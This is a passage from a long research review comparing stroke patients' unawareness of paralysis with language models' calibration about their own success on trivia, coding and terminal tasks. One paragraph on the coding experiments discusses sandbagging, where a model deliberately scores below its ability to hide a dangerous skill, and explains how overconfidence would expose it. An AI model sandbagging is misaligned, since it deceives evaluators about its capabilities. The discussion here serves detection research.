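In *The Motor Unawareness Assessment (MUNA)*, Moro, Besharati and colleagues present a test that combines questions about paralysis with attempts at movement and observations of behaviour. They gave its 40 items to 131 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and analysed the results of 100, of whom 48 had anosognosia. They excluded most of the other 31 because too many answers were missing. Nearly every item is scored 0 for awareness, 1 for doubt, and 2 for unawareness or an abnormal feeling about the limb. Some items need no verbal answer. In one, the examiner puts a tray of glasses on the table and watches whether the patient tries to lift it as if both hands worked or takes it by the middle with the good hand.

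Moro, Besharati and colleagues used principal component analysis to group MUNA items whose scores tend to rise and fall together. They found five groups: explicit awareness of the paralysis, implicit awareness shown in behaviour, the feeling that the limb is one's own, the feeling of controlling its movements, and emotional reactions to it. Only the two awareness scores distinguished patients with anosognosia from the rest. Explicit awareness separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.96. That figure overstates how well the MUNA detects anosognosia, because the researchers had used two older interviews to decide who had the condition, and many of the MUNA's questions come from those interviews.

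The MUNA results offer little support for treating emergent awareness as a separate ability. In three items, the patient tries to raise the paralysed arm, or the examiner moves it, and the patient then says whether it moved or feels weak. These items fell into the same group as general questions about the paralysis and daily life, meaning that patients who denied the paralysis in conversation also tended to deny it when confronted with it. However, Moro, Besharati and colleagues classified 14 of the 48 patients with anosognosia (29%) as having spared emergent awareness.

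The battery also has three items labelled "anticipatory awareness", which ask whether the patient will be able to move the limbs or walk in a week. A patient who wrongly says yes may just be hoping for a quick recovery. To find out whether patients foresee trouble in their present condition, an examiner has to ask about a task they are about to attempt.

### Three ratings of the same action

Kirsch and colleagues recruited 26 patients from seven London stroke wards, all within four months of a right-hemisphere stroke that had paralysed their left side. Eleven had anosognosia and 15 did not, according to Berti's interview, in which the examiner asks patients to touch the examiner's hand with their paralysed hand. Many patients with such damage also have neglect, which is inattention to one side of space, usually the left. Neglect and anosognosia can occur separately, but the researchers suspected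 that patients who attend poorly to the left might learn less from a failure there.

They therefore ran the test once on each side. The examiner placed an object 30 cm to the left or right of the patient's midline: a pair of gloves, a knife and fork, or a shirt to button. Each patient then went through the same steps:

1. The patient predicted how well, "in your current state", they would manage the action with both hands, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely well).
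2. The patient tried the action for up to a minute.
3. The patient rated how well the attempt had gone, on the same scale.
4. Without a break, the patient predicted again how well they would manage the action in their current state.

Patients also scored their confidence in each rating from 0 to 5. After at least 20 to 30 minutes' rest, they repeated the procedure on the other side with a different object. The order of the sides varied between patients. The rating scales were vertical so that neglect of the left could not distort the answers.

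None of the patients could perform any of the actions, so the correct rating was always 0. Before the attempt, patients with anosognosia rated themselves much higher than the other patients did (p < 0.001). The side the object was on made no difference. Across both groups, higher first predictions correlated with greater unawareness on a separate clinical scale (0.59), which suggests that the task measures anosognosia.

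After the attempt, patients with anosognosia lowered their ratings (p = 0.002), and the object's side again made no significant difference. However, two patients rated the attempt higher than their prediction when the object was on the right, as did one when it was on the left. A patient who lowers a rating may still not fully admit the failure. Someone who drops from 8 to 3, for example, has noticed that something went wrong but is still overrating an action that did not happen.

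When the object had been on the left, the side that neglect affects, patients' final predictions were significantly higher than their ratings of the failed attempt (p = 0.003). Only three of the 11 patients repeated the rating they had just given, and most of the others raised it. When the object had been on the right, only three of ten patients raised their rating, and the average rise was not significant (p = 0.177).

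Comparing the two sides directly is a better test of the difference than two separate p-values. That comparison gave p = 0.040, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to about 195% of the observed difference. The true difference could therefore be negligible or nearly twice as large as the observed one.

The number of these patients who noticed their failure is also surprisingly high. Moro, Pernigo and colleagues found emergent awareness in only three of 12 patients (25%), close to the 29% in the MUNA study. Much of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted. Moro, Pernigo and colleagues looked for a change in what patients said about their disability once they tried to act. Kirsch and colleagues asked only how well one attempt had gone, and a patient can rate an attempt poorly without admitting to any lasting problem.

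These patients are hard to reconcile with Crosson's pyramid, in which noticing errors (emergent awareness) depends on general knowledge of the deficit. Most of them could report that an attempt had gone badly, even though they had all failed an interview about their paralysis. A defender of the pyramid could reply that emergent awareness means recognising the error as a result of the paralysis, which the patient who blamed the surroundings had not done. On this reading, the patients fit the pyramid, but only if "noticing" an error includes knowing its cause.

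### How far one failure should move a prediction

A higher prediction after a failure is not necessarily a mistake in reasoning. Someone who expected to do well, and then did badly once, might reasonably expect something in between next time. Kirsch and colleagues used a standard rule from Bayesian statistics to work out how far each patient's prediction should have moved:

new prediction = old prediction + w × (rating of the attempt − old prediction)

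The weight w is the share of the patient's total confidence that belongs to the rating of the attempt:

w = confidence in the rating of the attempt / (confidence in the rating of the attempt + confidence in the old prediction)

Suppose a patient first predicts 8, then rates the attempt at 1, with a confidence of 3 both times. The weight is 3 / (3 + 3) = 0.5, so the new prediction should be 8 + 0.5 × (1 − 8) = 4.5. If the patient's confidence were 4 in the old prediction and 2 in the rating, the weight would fall to 2 / (2 + 4) = 1/3, and the new prediction should be about 5.7.

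In the second version of the rule, the weight depends on neglect and not on stated confidence:

w = 1 / (1 + neglect score)

The neglect score comes from two pencil-and-paper tests. In one, patients cross out lines scattered over a page, and in the other, they mark the middle of lines. Kirsch and colleagues rescaled each test from 0 (no bias to one side) to 100 (the greatest possible bias) and averaged the two. The table shows the results of both versions for a first prediction of 8 and an attempt rated at 1, assuming that the formula uses the neglect score on the 0 to 100 scale.

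| Version of the rule | Patient | Weight on the failure | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 3 in the old prediction, 3 in the rating of the attempt | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| Confidence | 4 in the old prediction, 2 in the rating of the attempt | 0.33 | 5.7 |
| Neglect | Score of 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Neglect | Score of 1 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| Neglect | Score of 20 | 0.05 | 7.7 |

On the left, patients moved less towards the observed failure than the confidence version predicted from their stated confidence (p = 0.042). The neglect version fitted what they did significantly better (p = 0.008). On the right, neither version differed significantly from what patients did. The first result is weak evidence against the confidence version because it comes from one of four such tests, but the direct comparison between the versions is more convincing.

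The better fit shows that patients' stated confidence was a poor guide to how much a failure on the left would affect their next prediction. Whether neglect was the reason is much less clear. As the table shows, the weight falls so steeply that for anyone with more than slight neglect, the rule amounts to repeating the first prediction. A rule that ignored neglect and had patients repeat their first prediction might have fitted just as well, but Kirsch and colleagues did not test one. Each patient also had a single neglect score, used for both sides, so the rule can't explain why the same patient would learn more from a failure on the right, and the evidence that the side matters comes from the ratings.

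A prediction that follows either rule can also be inaccurate. The confidence version assumes that the ability has stayed the same and combines two uncertain estimates of it. A stroke changes the ability, so a lifetime of putting on gloves is not evidence that a patient can do it with a paralysed hand. If a patient follows the rule perfectly and predicts 4.5, the prediction is still 4.5 points too high.

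### Why the failure might not count

Marcel and colleagues found that some patients were aware of a failed movement but quickly forgot it. Forgetting probably doesn't explain Kirsch's results, because patients made the new prediction immediately after rating the attempt. Some patients may have wanted to be consistent, since the examiner was repeating a question they had answered a minute or two earlier. That could explain why their predictions moved back towards the first answer, but not why they did so more on the left.

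Kirsch and colleagues suggest that patients register the error but treat it as relevant only when and where it happened. The patient who expected to manage the gloves at home fits this description. Other patients' predictions also change with the circumstances. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects* describes patients who say they can get up and walk, but expect great difficulty when facing a flight of stairs. Similarly, a patient might say they can wash a spoon with both hands but expect trouble with a butcher's knife.

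Another explanation comes from the two-factor theory of delusions, which *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reviews. The first factor is a deficit that causes a false belief, and the second is an impaired ability to reject that belief when it conflicts with the evidence. Patients with anosognosia often blame a failed movement on an old or current ailment, which lets them accept the failure and keep the belief. Kirsch's results are also compatible with this theory, because a patient who can't reject a false belief and one who thinks the failure is irrelevant would both predict success again. The ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish these patients.

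Whatever the cause, a therapist cannot assume that a patient who admits a failure has learned from it. Kirsch and colleagues suggest testing whether feedback works better on the right. This matters for error-based rehabilitation, in which patients practise by confronting their own failed actions. Some language models similarly remain confident about the next task after repeated failures.

### Few patients and no successes

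The comparison between the sides is based on ten patients who each attempted one action per side. The two actions were different, so an effect of the object could be mistaken for an effect of the side. A patient might find it easier to expect success on a second try with gloves than with shirt buttons. Kirsch and colleagues randomised the objects as far as they could, but three objects do not divide evenly among so few patients. They also did not track where patients were looking, so a patient with an object on the left may have attended to it more or less than the researchers intended.

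The aware patients could not show how much people normally revise their predictions, because they had predicted failure from the start and had little to revise. *Updating Prospective Self-Efficacy Beliefs About Cardiac Interoception in Anorexia Nervosa*, a later study with a similar design, included healthy people as well as patients with anorexia. Participants counted their own heartbeats and predicted how accurate they would be. Their next predictions depended more on how well they thought they had done than on how well they had actually done, and this link was closer in the healthy people than in the patients. This suggests that people normally carry their judgement of one attempt into the next prediction, but counting heartbeats is too unlike using a paralysed arm to show how much the prediction should change.

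Kirsch and colleagues also compared the patients' brain scans with their ratings. High predictions after a failure on the left were associated with damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, to nearby temporal and parietal areas, and to fibres that connect parts of an attention network. The researchers called this analysis exploratory because 26 patients were too few for strict statistical correction. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues' *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (2019), a study of 174 patients, had already linked anosognosia to damage in the same network. But it used Bisiach's scale to identify anosognosia, so it can't show which damage makes someone predict success again after admitting a failure.

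All of Kirsch's patients had right-hemisphere damage, so it is unknown whether people with left-hemisphere strokes behave the same way. Left-hemisphere damage often impairs language, and *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* notes that the usual interviews depend on language, so unawareness is harder to detect in these patients. Cocchini and colleagues used drawings of everyday actions instead and found signs of anosognosia in 40% of the 30 left-hemisphere patients they could assess.

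The experiment's most important limit for a comparison with AI systems is that every attempt failed. The ratings can therefore show overconfidence but not discrimination, because measuring discrimination requires at least one success. A patient who answered 0 to everything would have looked perfectly aware, even if he would also have given 0 to combing his hair with his good hand. Including one-handed tasks alongside the two-handed ones would identify such a patient. It would also show whether patients with anosognosia overrate all tasks about equally or still expect more trouble with the ones they cannot do.

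## Chatbots and people answering questions: confidence before and after

A language model can answer thousands of questions, get some right and some wrong, and estimate the probability that it is correct before and after each answer. Researchers can therefore measure both its overconfidence and its discrimination, which is how well its estimates separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination could not be measured in the stroke patients because they failed every attempt.

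### P(IK) and P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measured confidence before and after answering in models built by the AI company Anthropic. The estimate made beforehand was P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, and the one made afterwards was P(True), the probability that a particular answer is true.

P(True) needs no extra training. The researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and the answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they read off the probability of "(A)". Without examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Calibration improved when the prompt contained 20 examples. For short answers, showing the model five answers it had produced to the same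 question also helped. Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

P(IK) did require training. The researchers collected 30 answers from the model to each question. If 20 were right, the correct value of P(IK) for that question was 20/30, or 67%. They added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole system to produce this value from the question alone, before answering. They also tried asking the model in words how confident it was, but saw no major gains in early experiments. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), a review, distinguishes confidence that a model states from confidence that researchers infer from its workings, and P(IK) is closer to the second kind.

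After training on trivia alone, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on school maths word problems. Training on several other kinds of task raised the word-problem score to 0.75. On unfamiliar tasks, the probabilities were often badly calibrated, and mostly too low.

A high AUROC doesn't prove that a model knows anything about itself, because it could come from learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues raised this worry and compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. But *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared many models in pairs to see whether differences in confidence matched differences in performance, and found that almost all calibration was shared between models. A model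 can evidently give useful advance estimates while knowing very little about its own particular weaknesses.

### The same games for people and chatbots

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four chatbots: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini (formerly Bard), and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. All the tested versions are now out of date.

In two of the five studies, people and chatbots predicted the winners of American football games or Oscars, then estimated how many of their predictions would be correct. People got 60.6% of the football games right and estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT got 66.4% and estimated 67.1%, while Bard got 56.7% and estimated 65.7%. For nine Oscar categories, people averaged 3.65 correct and estimated 4.29. ChatGPT averaged 5.20 and estimated 5.83, while Gemini averaged 6.13 and estimated 6.13. No participant gave an estimate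 before predicting, so these studies can't show whether any of them revised one.

The other three studies asked both before and after:

- In the drawing game, participants guessed what 20 quick sketches depicted.
- The trivia questions asked whether a number was higher or lower than a given value. One concerned how many baseball players had hit exactly one home run in 2024.
- The campus questions were also two-way choices, about grades, course ratings and shop prices at an unnamed university.

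Each study began with a short practice round in which participants learned the right answers. They then predicted how many questions they would get right in the main round, answered them without feedback, and estimated how many they had got right. Cash and colleagues tested 164 people on the drawings and 110 on each of the other tasks. They ran each chatbot 30 times on the drawings and 100 times on the others.

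The last column of the table shows the average miss, which is the average absolute difference between a participant's estimate and score. Cash and colleagues call this "calibration error", but it is not the expected calibration error used for probabilities.

| Task | Participant | Predicted | Score | Estimated afterwards | Average miss, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings (20) | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 | 2.95 → 2.36 |
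| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 | 1.47 → 3.67 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 | 9.10 → 13.47 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 | 3.51 → 3.72 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 | 3.39 → 3.42 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 | 2.15 → 1.44 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 | 2.50 → 2.07 |
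| Campus (30) | People | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

People's estimates became more accurate in the drawing game (p = 0.003) and marginally so on the campus questions (p = 0.07). The average error in their estimates did not change significantly on the trivia. The chatbots' estimates improved in three of the ten comparisons, got worse in six and stayed about the same in one. Haiku improved both times, but ChatGPT and Gemini never did. Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a university news article about the research, that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations, but the Haiku results contradict this.

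Gemini recognised fewer than one drawing in 20, having predicted about ten, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14. If it did as badly in practice as in the main round, it had probably just missed all five practice drawings and seen the right answers, so it had some warning. Cash told Bittel that Gemini "didn't know that it was bad at Pictionary".

Participants also rated their confidence in each guess, and Gemini still tended to give higher ratings to the few drawings it got right. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.74, close to the 0.79 for people. Gemini made only about 28 correct guesses in 600, so the true figure could be as low as 0.62 or as high as 0.85, but even the low end is better than chance. Agent B, discussed earlier, showed the same pattern, with estimates that were much too high but still separated passes from failures.

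The comparison with a paralysed patient is loose. A patient who fails to put on gloves can see that they are not on, but in the main round Gemini had no such sign that a guess was wrong.

### Revising an estimate without learning anything

People and Haiku lowered their estimates on every task, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs. A fixed tendency to become more or less confident could explain many of the improvements. For example, Sonnet underestimated its trivia score by about two questions, so raising its estimate made it more accurate. Its prediction for the campus questions was already nearly right, and a similar rise made it less accurate.

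A habit of lowering every estimate by the same amount can't reduce the average miss by more than that amount. Haiku lowered its estimates by 1.07 questions on the trivia, and its average miss fell by 0.43. On the campus questions, it lowered them by 0.56 and its average miss fell by 0.34. Such a habit could account for both improvements. It could also account for people's improvement on the campus questions, where they lowered their estimates by 1.24 and their average miss fell by 0.56.

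In the drawing game, people lowered their estimates by only 0.23 on average, but the average gap between estimate and score fell by 0.59, so a habit of lowering estimates by a fixed amount can't explain all of the improvement. Some people probably noticed how they had done, though others may just have given less extreme estimates the second time. The published averages, spreads and test statistics imply that the correlation between people's estimates and their scores rose only slightly, from about 0.30 to about 0.37, which could easily be due to chance.

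In the other two tasks, people had little to notice about their own performance because they scored close to chance. They averaged 11.52 on the trivia and 15.45 on the campus questions, where guessing would average 11 and 15. When scores are mostly luck, even a very self-aware person can't tell a good round from a bad one. Cash and colleagues conclude that people gain insight from doing a task and that chatbots largely don't, but the evidence about people comes mainly from one drawing game. The evidence that ChatGPT and Gemini became more overconfident in that game is much stronger.

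Their rising confidence is a warning sign in itself. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to give both estimates, describes them as probabilities based on different information:

before: P(correct | question)

after: P(correct | question, working, answer)

If a model is well calibrated, its confidence before answering equals its average confidence afterwards, taken over all the answers it might give. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that it will answer a question correctly. After answering, it might rate a convincing answer at 90% and a doubtful one at 15%. If convincing answers come up 60% of the time, the average is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60. Over many tasks, answering should spread the estimates out without changing their average. If a model's estimates rise on average, it is either too modest beforehand or too confident afterwards, and the scores show that ChatGPT and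 Gemini were too confident afterwards.

Later models may do better. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence estimates made before and after answering, on 1,800 samples in each of several subjects. In nearly all settings, the estimate made after answering was better calibrated and a better guide to which answers were right. The gains were modest, and largest in maths. These results may differ from those of Cash and colleagues partly because judging a single answer is different from estimating a total over 20 or 30.

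### Knowing one's weak subjects

Patient questionnaires cover general abilities, such as handling money. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is identifying which subjects it is good at. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models from eight laboratories on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in eight subjects, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning. Most were open models that newer models have since outperformed.

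Wang used the models' choices to answer or skip single questions to infer how well they could judge their own accuracy, rather than asking them to forecast their scores by subject. In one version, a right answer scored three points, a wrong one lost a point, and skipping scored one. If the chance of being right is p, answering has a higher expected score than skipping when 3p − (1 − p) > 1, or p > 50%. A model that could judge its chances accurately would therefore skip the questions it was more likely to get wrong than right.

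In another version, the model bet between one and ten points on its answer. These bets are harder to interpret. If p is the probability that the answer is right, a stake of w points has an expected gain of w(2p − 1), so the best stake is ten whenever p is above 50%. A model that bets ten points when it is 55% sure looks overconfident, even though it chose the best stake.

Wang concludes that the models had some idea of their stronger and weaker subjects, but were overconfident. One measure behind this conclusion, the "MIRROR gap", is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when betting and its accuracy when answering freely. It does not involve confidence, and absolute differences are never negative, so finding a positive gap in every model is not evidence of overconfidence.

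For tasks that combined two subjects, Wang did ask for a forecast, naming the subjects in the prompt and asking the model how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it would answer correctly. It is easy to overlook how much harder combining subjects makes a task. If the parts are independent, a model that gets 70% in each subject will get both parts right only about 49% of the time.

Wang scored these forecasts with a "compositional calibration error":

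average of (|forecast − accuracy| on the mixed task − |forecast − accuracy| in its main subject)

A score of zero means the model forecasts mixed tasks no worse than single subjects. In the first version, with about 25 tasks and 15 models, scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.94. In a second version, with 112 tasks covering every pair of subjects, they ranged from 0.43 to 0.76.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. The formula takes the gap separately for each task, and a single attempt is either right or wrong. A perfectly calibrated model that reports 50% confidence and is right half the time would therefore have a gap of 0.5 on every task. If the gap in the main subject uses average accuracy over many questions, it could be close to zero, and the model would score about 0.5 despite being perfectly calibrated. The average confidence and accuracy figures from the second version are more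 informative. Every model's average confidence was above 73% and its accuracy was below 54%, so all of them were overconfident on mixed tasks by at least 19 points.

Wang also tested whether models take their weak subjects into account when choosing how to handle a task. Each of 597 tasks had two parts from different subjects, and the model could attempt each part alone, use a tool or hand the part over. A subject counted as weak if the model's earlier accuracy in it was below the model's own median. Wang measured how often models attempted a part in a weak subject alone and got it wrong.

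| Condition | Share of weak-subject parts attempted alone and failed |
|---|---|
| No extra information | 0.600 |
| Model sees its own scores by subject | 0.605 |
| Model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| An outside program hands over parts in weak subjects | 0.143 |

Showing a model its scores gives it outside information about its general abilities, but this made no difference. Similarly, the patients Anton described admitted to being paralysed on one side but still tried to knit. Wang's explanation is that models have information about their limits but fail to act on it. However, the instruction reduced failures somewhat, so part of the problem may be that models were given no clear reason to hold back. A score for a whole subject is also only a rough guide to how a model will do on a particular question.

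In the last condition, the outside program makes the decision, so the condition doesn't test the model's self-knowledge. In Crosson's terms, the program is an external compensation, like the relative who hands over the shopping list. A drawback is that the program handed over about half of the parts, and the model would have got 39% of those right. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, since failures fell by 76% in Wang's main analysis but by as little as 53% in the others.

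In another of Wang's experiments, models received feedback on their answers in one subject. Afterwards, most of them bet about as much on related questions as on unrelated ones, so the feedback barely affected their next bets.

### Bigger models and withdrawn answers

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions. After most answers, the model had to keep or withdraw the answer and indicate whether it would bet on being right. The main score is the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn minus the percentage of right answers withdrawn. A model that withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores +40 points, while one that keeps everything scores zero.

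On the 90 questions designed to test self-monitoring, larger models did better in one family, worse in another and about the same in a third:

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | +17.1 | +22.4 | +27.7 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | +30.1 | +21.8 | +11.2 |
| Gemma (Google) | +18.3 | +18.3 | +16.7 |

The Qwen decline is not a general effect of size. The largest Qwen model is a specialised coding model, and when Cacioli averaged over five kinds of task, it scored slightly higher than the smallest (+31.2 against +29.5). The OpenAI models still improved with size on that average. Each model took the test only once. If a model got 20 of the 90 questions wrong, its withdrawal rate on those 20 would have a standard error of about ten points, so several of the differences in the table could be noise.

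Some models may not have treated "withdraw" as an admission of error. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers on most tasks, although nearly all of them were right. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) found that on about a third of all questions, DeepSeek-R1 both withdrew its answer and bet that the answer was correct. A single forced choice can therefore misrepresent a model's confidence.

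Cacioli also tried to compare models' judgement before and after answering. On 72 further questions, models chose in advance whether to answer directly, take a hint for half the credit, or decline for a quarter of the credit. The share of questions they answered directly correlated at only 0.17 with their withdrawal scores (95% interval −0.29 to 0.57). That interval excludes the correlation of 0.717 that O'Keeffe and colleagues found between predicting and noticing in people, but those people predicted their scores, whereas the models chose how to answer. A model that knows the answers can also answer directly without having poor foresight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and its score of 0.91 suggests that this was nearly always the right choice.

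### Solving the question silently

A model asked how likely it is to answer a question correctly might work out the answer first and then judge it. Its estimates before and after answering would then both be reviews of an answer, and comparing them would reveal little about how well it predicts its own performance. The prompt in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) includes the instruction "Do not solve it at all", but that doesn't guarantee the model will comply. People also answer first, and someone asked whether they know the capital of Peru will usually think of Lima before saying yes.

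How serious the problem is depends on how much work the answer takes. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) timed both kinds of estimate in a small model. An estimate taken straight after the model read the question was ready in 25 to 44 milliseconds, while answering first took tens to hundreds of seconds. A model could plausibly recall a fact within milliseconds, but not carry out a long chain of reasoning. The early estimates were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which suggests the model had not already produced and checked the answer.

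Results from maths are consistent with this. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found that answering improved the estimates most in maths, where the working reveals the most. A model's internal state before it writes its first word helps to predict whether it will be right, but *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that such predictions generalise poorly to maths. Some prediction without a solution still seems possible. P(IK), which came from the question alone, reached an AUROC of 0.75 on word problems that models solved by writing out their reasoning. It may have reflected the difficulty of each problem rather than a solution to it.

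Researchers can reduce the overlap by asking for the confidence rating and the answer separately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used three prompts, one asking only for a solution, one only for a confidence rating, and one for a rating followed by a solution. Researchers can then compare the model's internal activity with and without solving. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that asking for confidence and the answer in separate prompts significantly reduced overconfidence. Separating them should matter less if the model silently produces and judges the same answer each time, though the change in wording could also have had an effect.

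The objection is strongest for reasoning models, which write out their working before they reply. Such a model can solve the whole problem in its working before it gives its forecast. An estimate is clearly a prediction only if the model gives it before any working.

The objection doesn't apply to the totals in Cash's experiments, because participants gave their predictions before the main round began. But a single prediction for a whole round can't show whether the participant knows which questions will be hard. In a long coding job, the agent can make a separate prediction for each task, and it is much less able to solve a task silently before predicting because it can't test its changes in advance.

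## Language models deciding which coding jobs to accept

An advance estimate is most useful when failure has serious consequences and the model can turn the job down. Barkan and colleagues studied this situation in three coding experiments. Models first estimated their chances of success on short tasks, then accepted or declined similar tasks for pay, and finally revised their estimates while working on longer tasks. Declining a job it would fail is a sign that a model has anticipatory awareness, just as writing a shopping list is for a man with a poor memory. A model can show this awareness even if it is bad at putting a number on its chances.

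### One estimate for each of 1,140 tasks

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, which contains 1,140 short programming tasks in Python. Barkan and colleagues showed each task to models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. They asked each model to estimate, without solving the task, the percentage chance that it would solve it in one attempt, and warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The model attempted the task separately. For reasoning models, the researchers set the reasoning allowance to zero so that the models could not work out a solution before giving an estimate.

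Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their estimates carried some information about which tasks they would solve. More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success. The Claude family was the only one whose overconfidence fell steadily with capability while its AUROC tended to rise, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

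The rise in AUROC is better evidence of growing self-knowledge than the fall in overconfidence, because a model that makes the same predictions but solves more tasks becomes less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models by a capability score that even includes BigCodeBench results.

As with P(IK), even a high AUROC may only mean that a model can recognise hard tasks. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* found that the link between confidence and performance collapsed without the items on which all the models agreed.

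Some researchers worry that a model might hide a dangerous ability by deliberately scoring below its true level, which they call sandbagging. Overconfidence could make this easier to detect, because a model can only hit a chosen score if it accurately predicts how well it would do if it tried. Suppose a model aims for 40% and predicts that it could score 80%, when it could really score 60%. It would spoil half its answers and end up with 30%. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models would miss their targets by enough for evaluators to notice.

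### Newer models on command-line tasks

The newest models in Barkan's experiments, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three later open models on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to do jobs such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository. The models were GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, with about nine billion each. Before attempting a task, each model saw only the description and estimated its chance of success five times, and the researchers averaged the estimates. The model then attempted the task up to 32 times, which gives a much more precise success rate than a single attempt.

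In the table, the average estimate is the success rate plus the reported overconfidence. TBLite has 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89.

| Model | Benchmark | Success rate | Average estimate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | +13 points |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | +15 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | +22 points |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | +24 points |
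| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | +38 points |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | +41 points |

On TBLite, the models' success rates differed by 31 points but their average estimates by only nine, so Qwen3.5-9B was the most overconfident mainly because it failed more often. Tmax-9B, a version of the same model with further training on terminal tasks, had a success rate 13 points higher and an average estimate about three points lower.

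All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark by nearly as much as their success rates fell. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell by about 20 points and its average estimate by about 17. The models evidently responded to difficulty, but their estimates were already too high on the easier benchmark.

It is less clear whether the estimates distinguished the tasks within a benchmark, because Suvarna and colleagues report Brier scores but no AUROC. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, and the two small models scored 0.30 and 0.40. Forecasting GLM-5.2's actual success rate of 73% for every task would have scored 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20, which is slightly better. If each model's estimates had all been lower by its average overconfidence, its Brier score would have fallen by the square of that amount. The scores would then have been 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, close to the 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24 from constant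 forecasts at each model's success rate. The models may still have ranked the tasks fairly well, since estimates that are too spread out also worsen the Brier score.

Two of the tasks illustrate how a model's estimates can either miss its limits or reflect them closely. On one, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On the other, GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once. Suvarna and colleagues chose these tasks as examples, so the tasks don't show which pattern is more common.

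### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In Barkan's second experiment, each model played a software contractor and received nine offers in turn, each for a BigCodeBench task. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined in the same reply. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether the code passed. It earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure. Earlier offers, submissions and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them without retraining.

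If p is the probability of success, the expected profit from accepting is:

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above 50%, so a contractor who wants to maximise average profit should accept jobs above that break-even point and decline those below it.

Barkan and colleagues wanted every model to have a 50% chance of being able to do each job, so they used 271 tasks that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all had failed. Each model went through all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable jobs. GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built the sequences, so they replaced the tasks that did not fit those two models.

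Half the jobs are solvable, so the average profit per contract is half the share of solvable jobs accepted minus half the share of unsolvable jobs accepted:

profit = $0.50 × (share of solvable jobs accepted − share of unsolvable jobs accepted)

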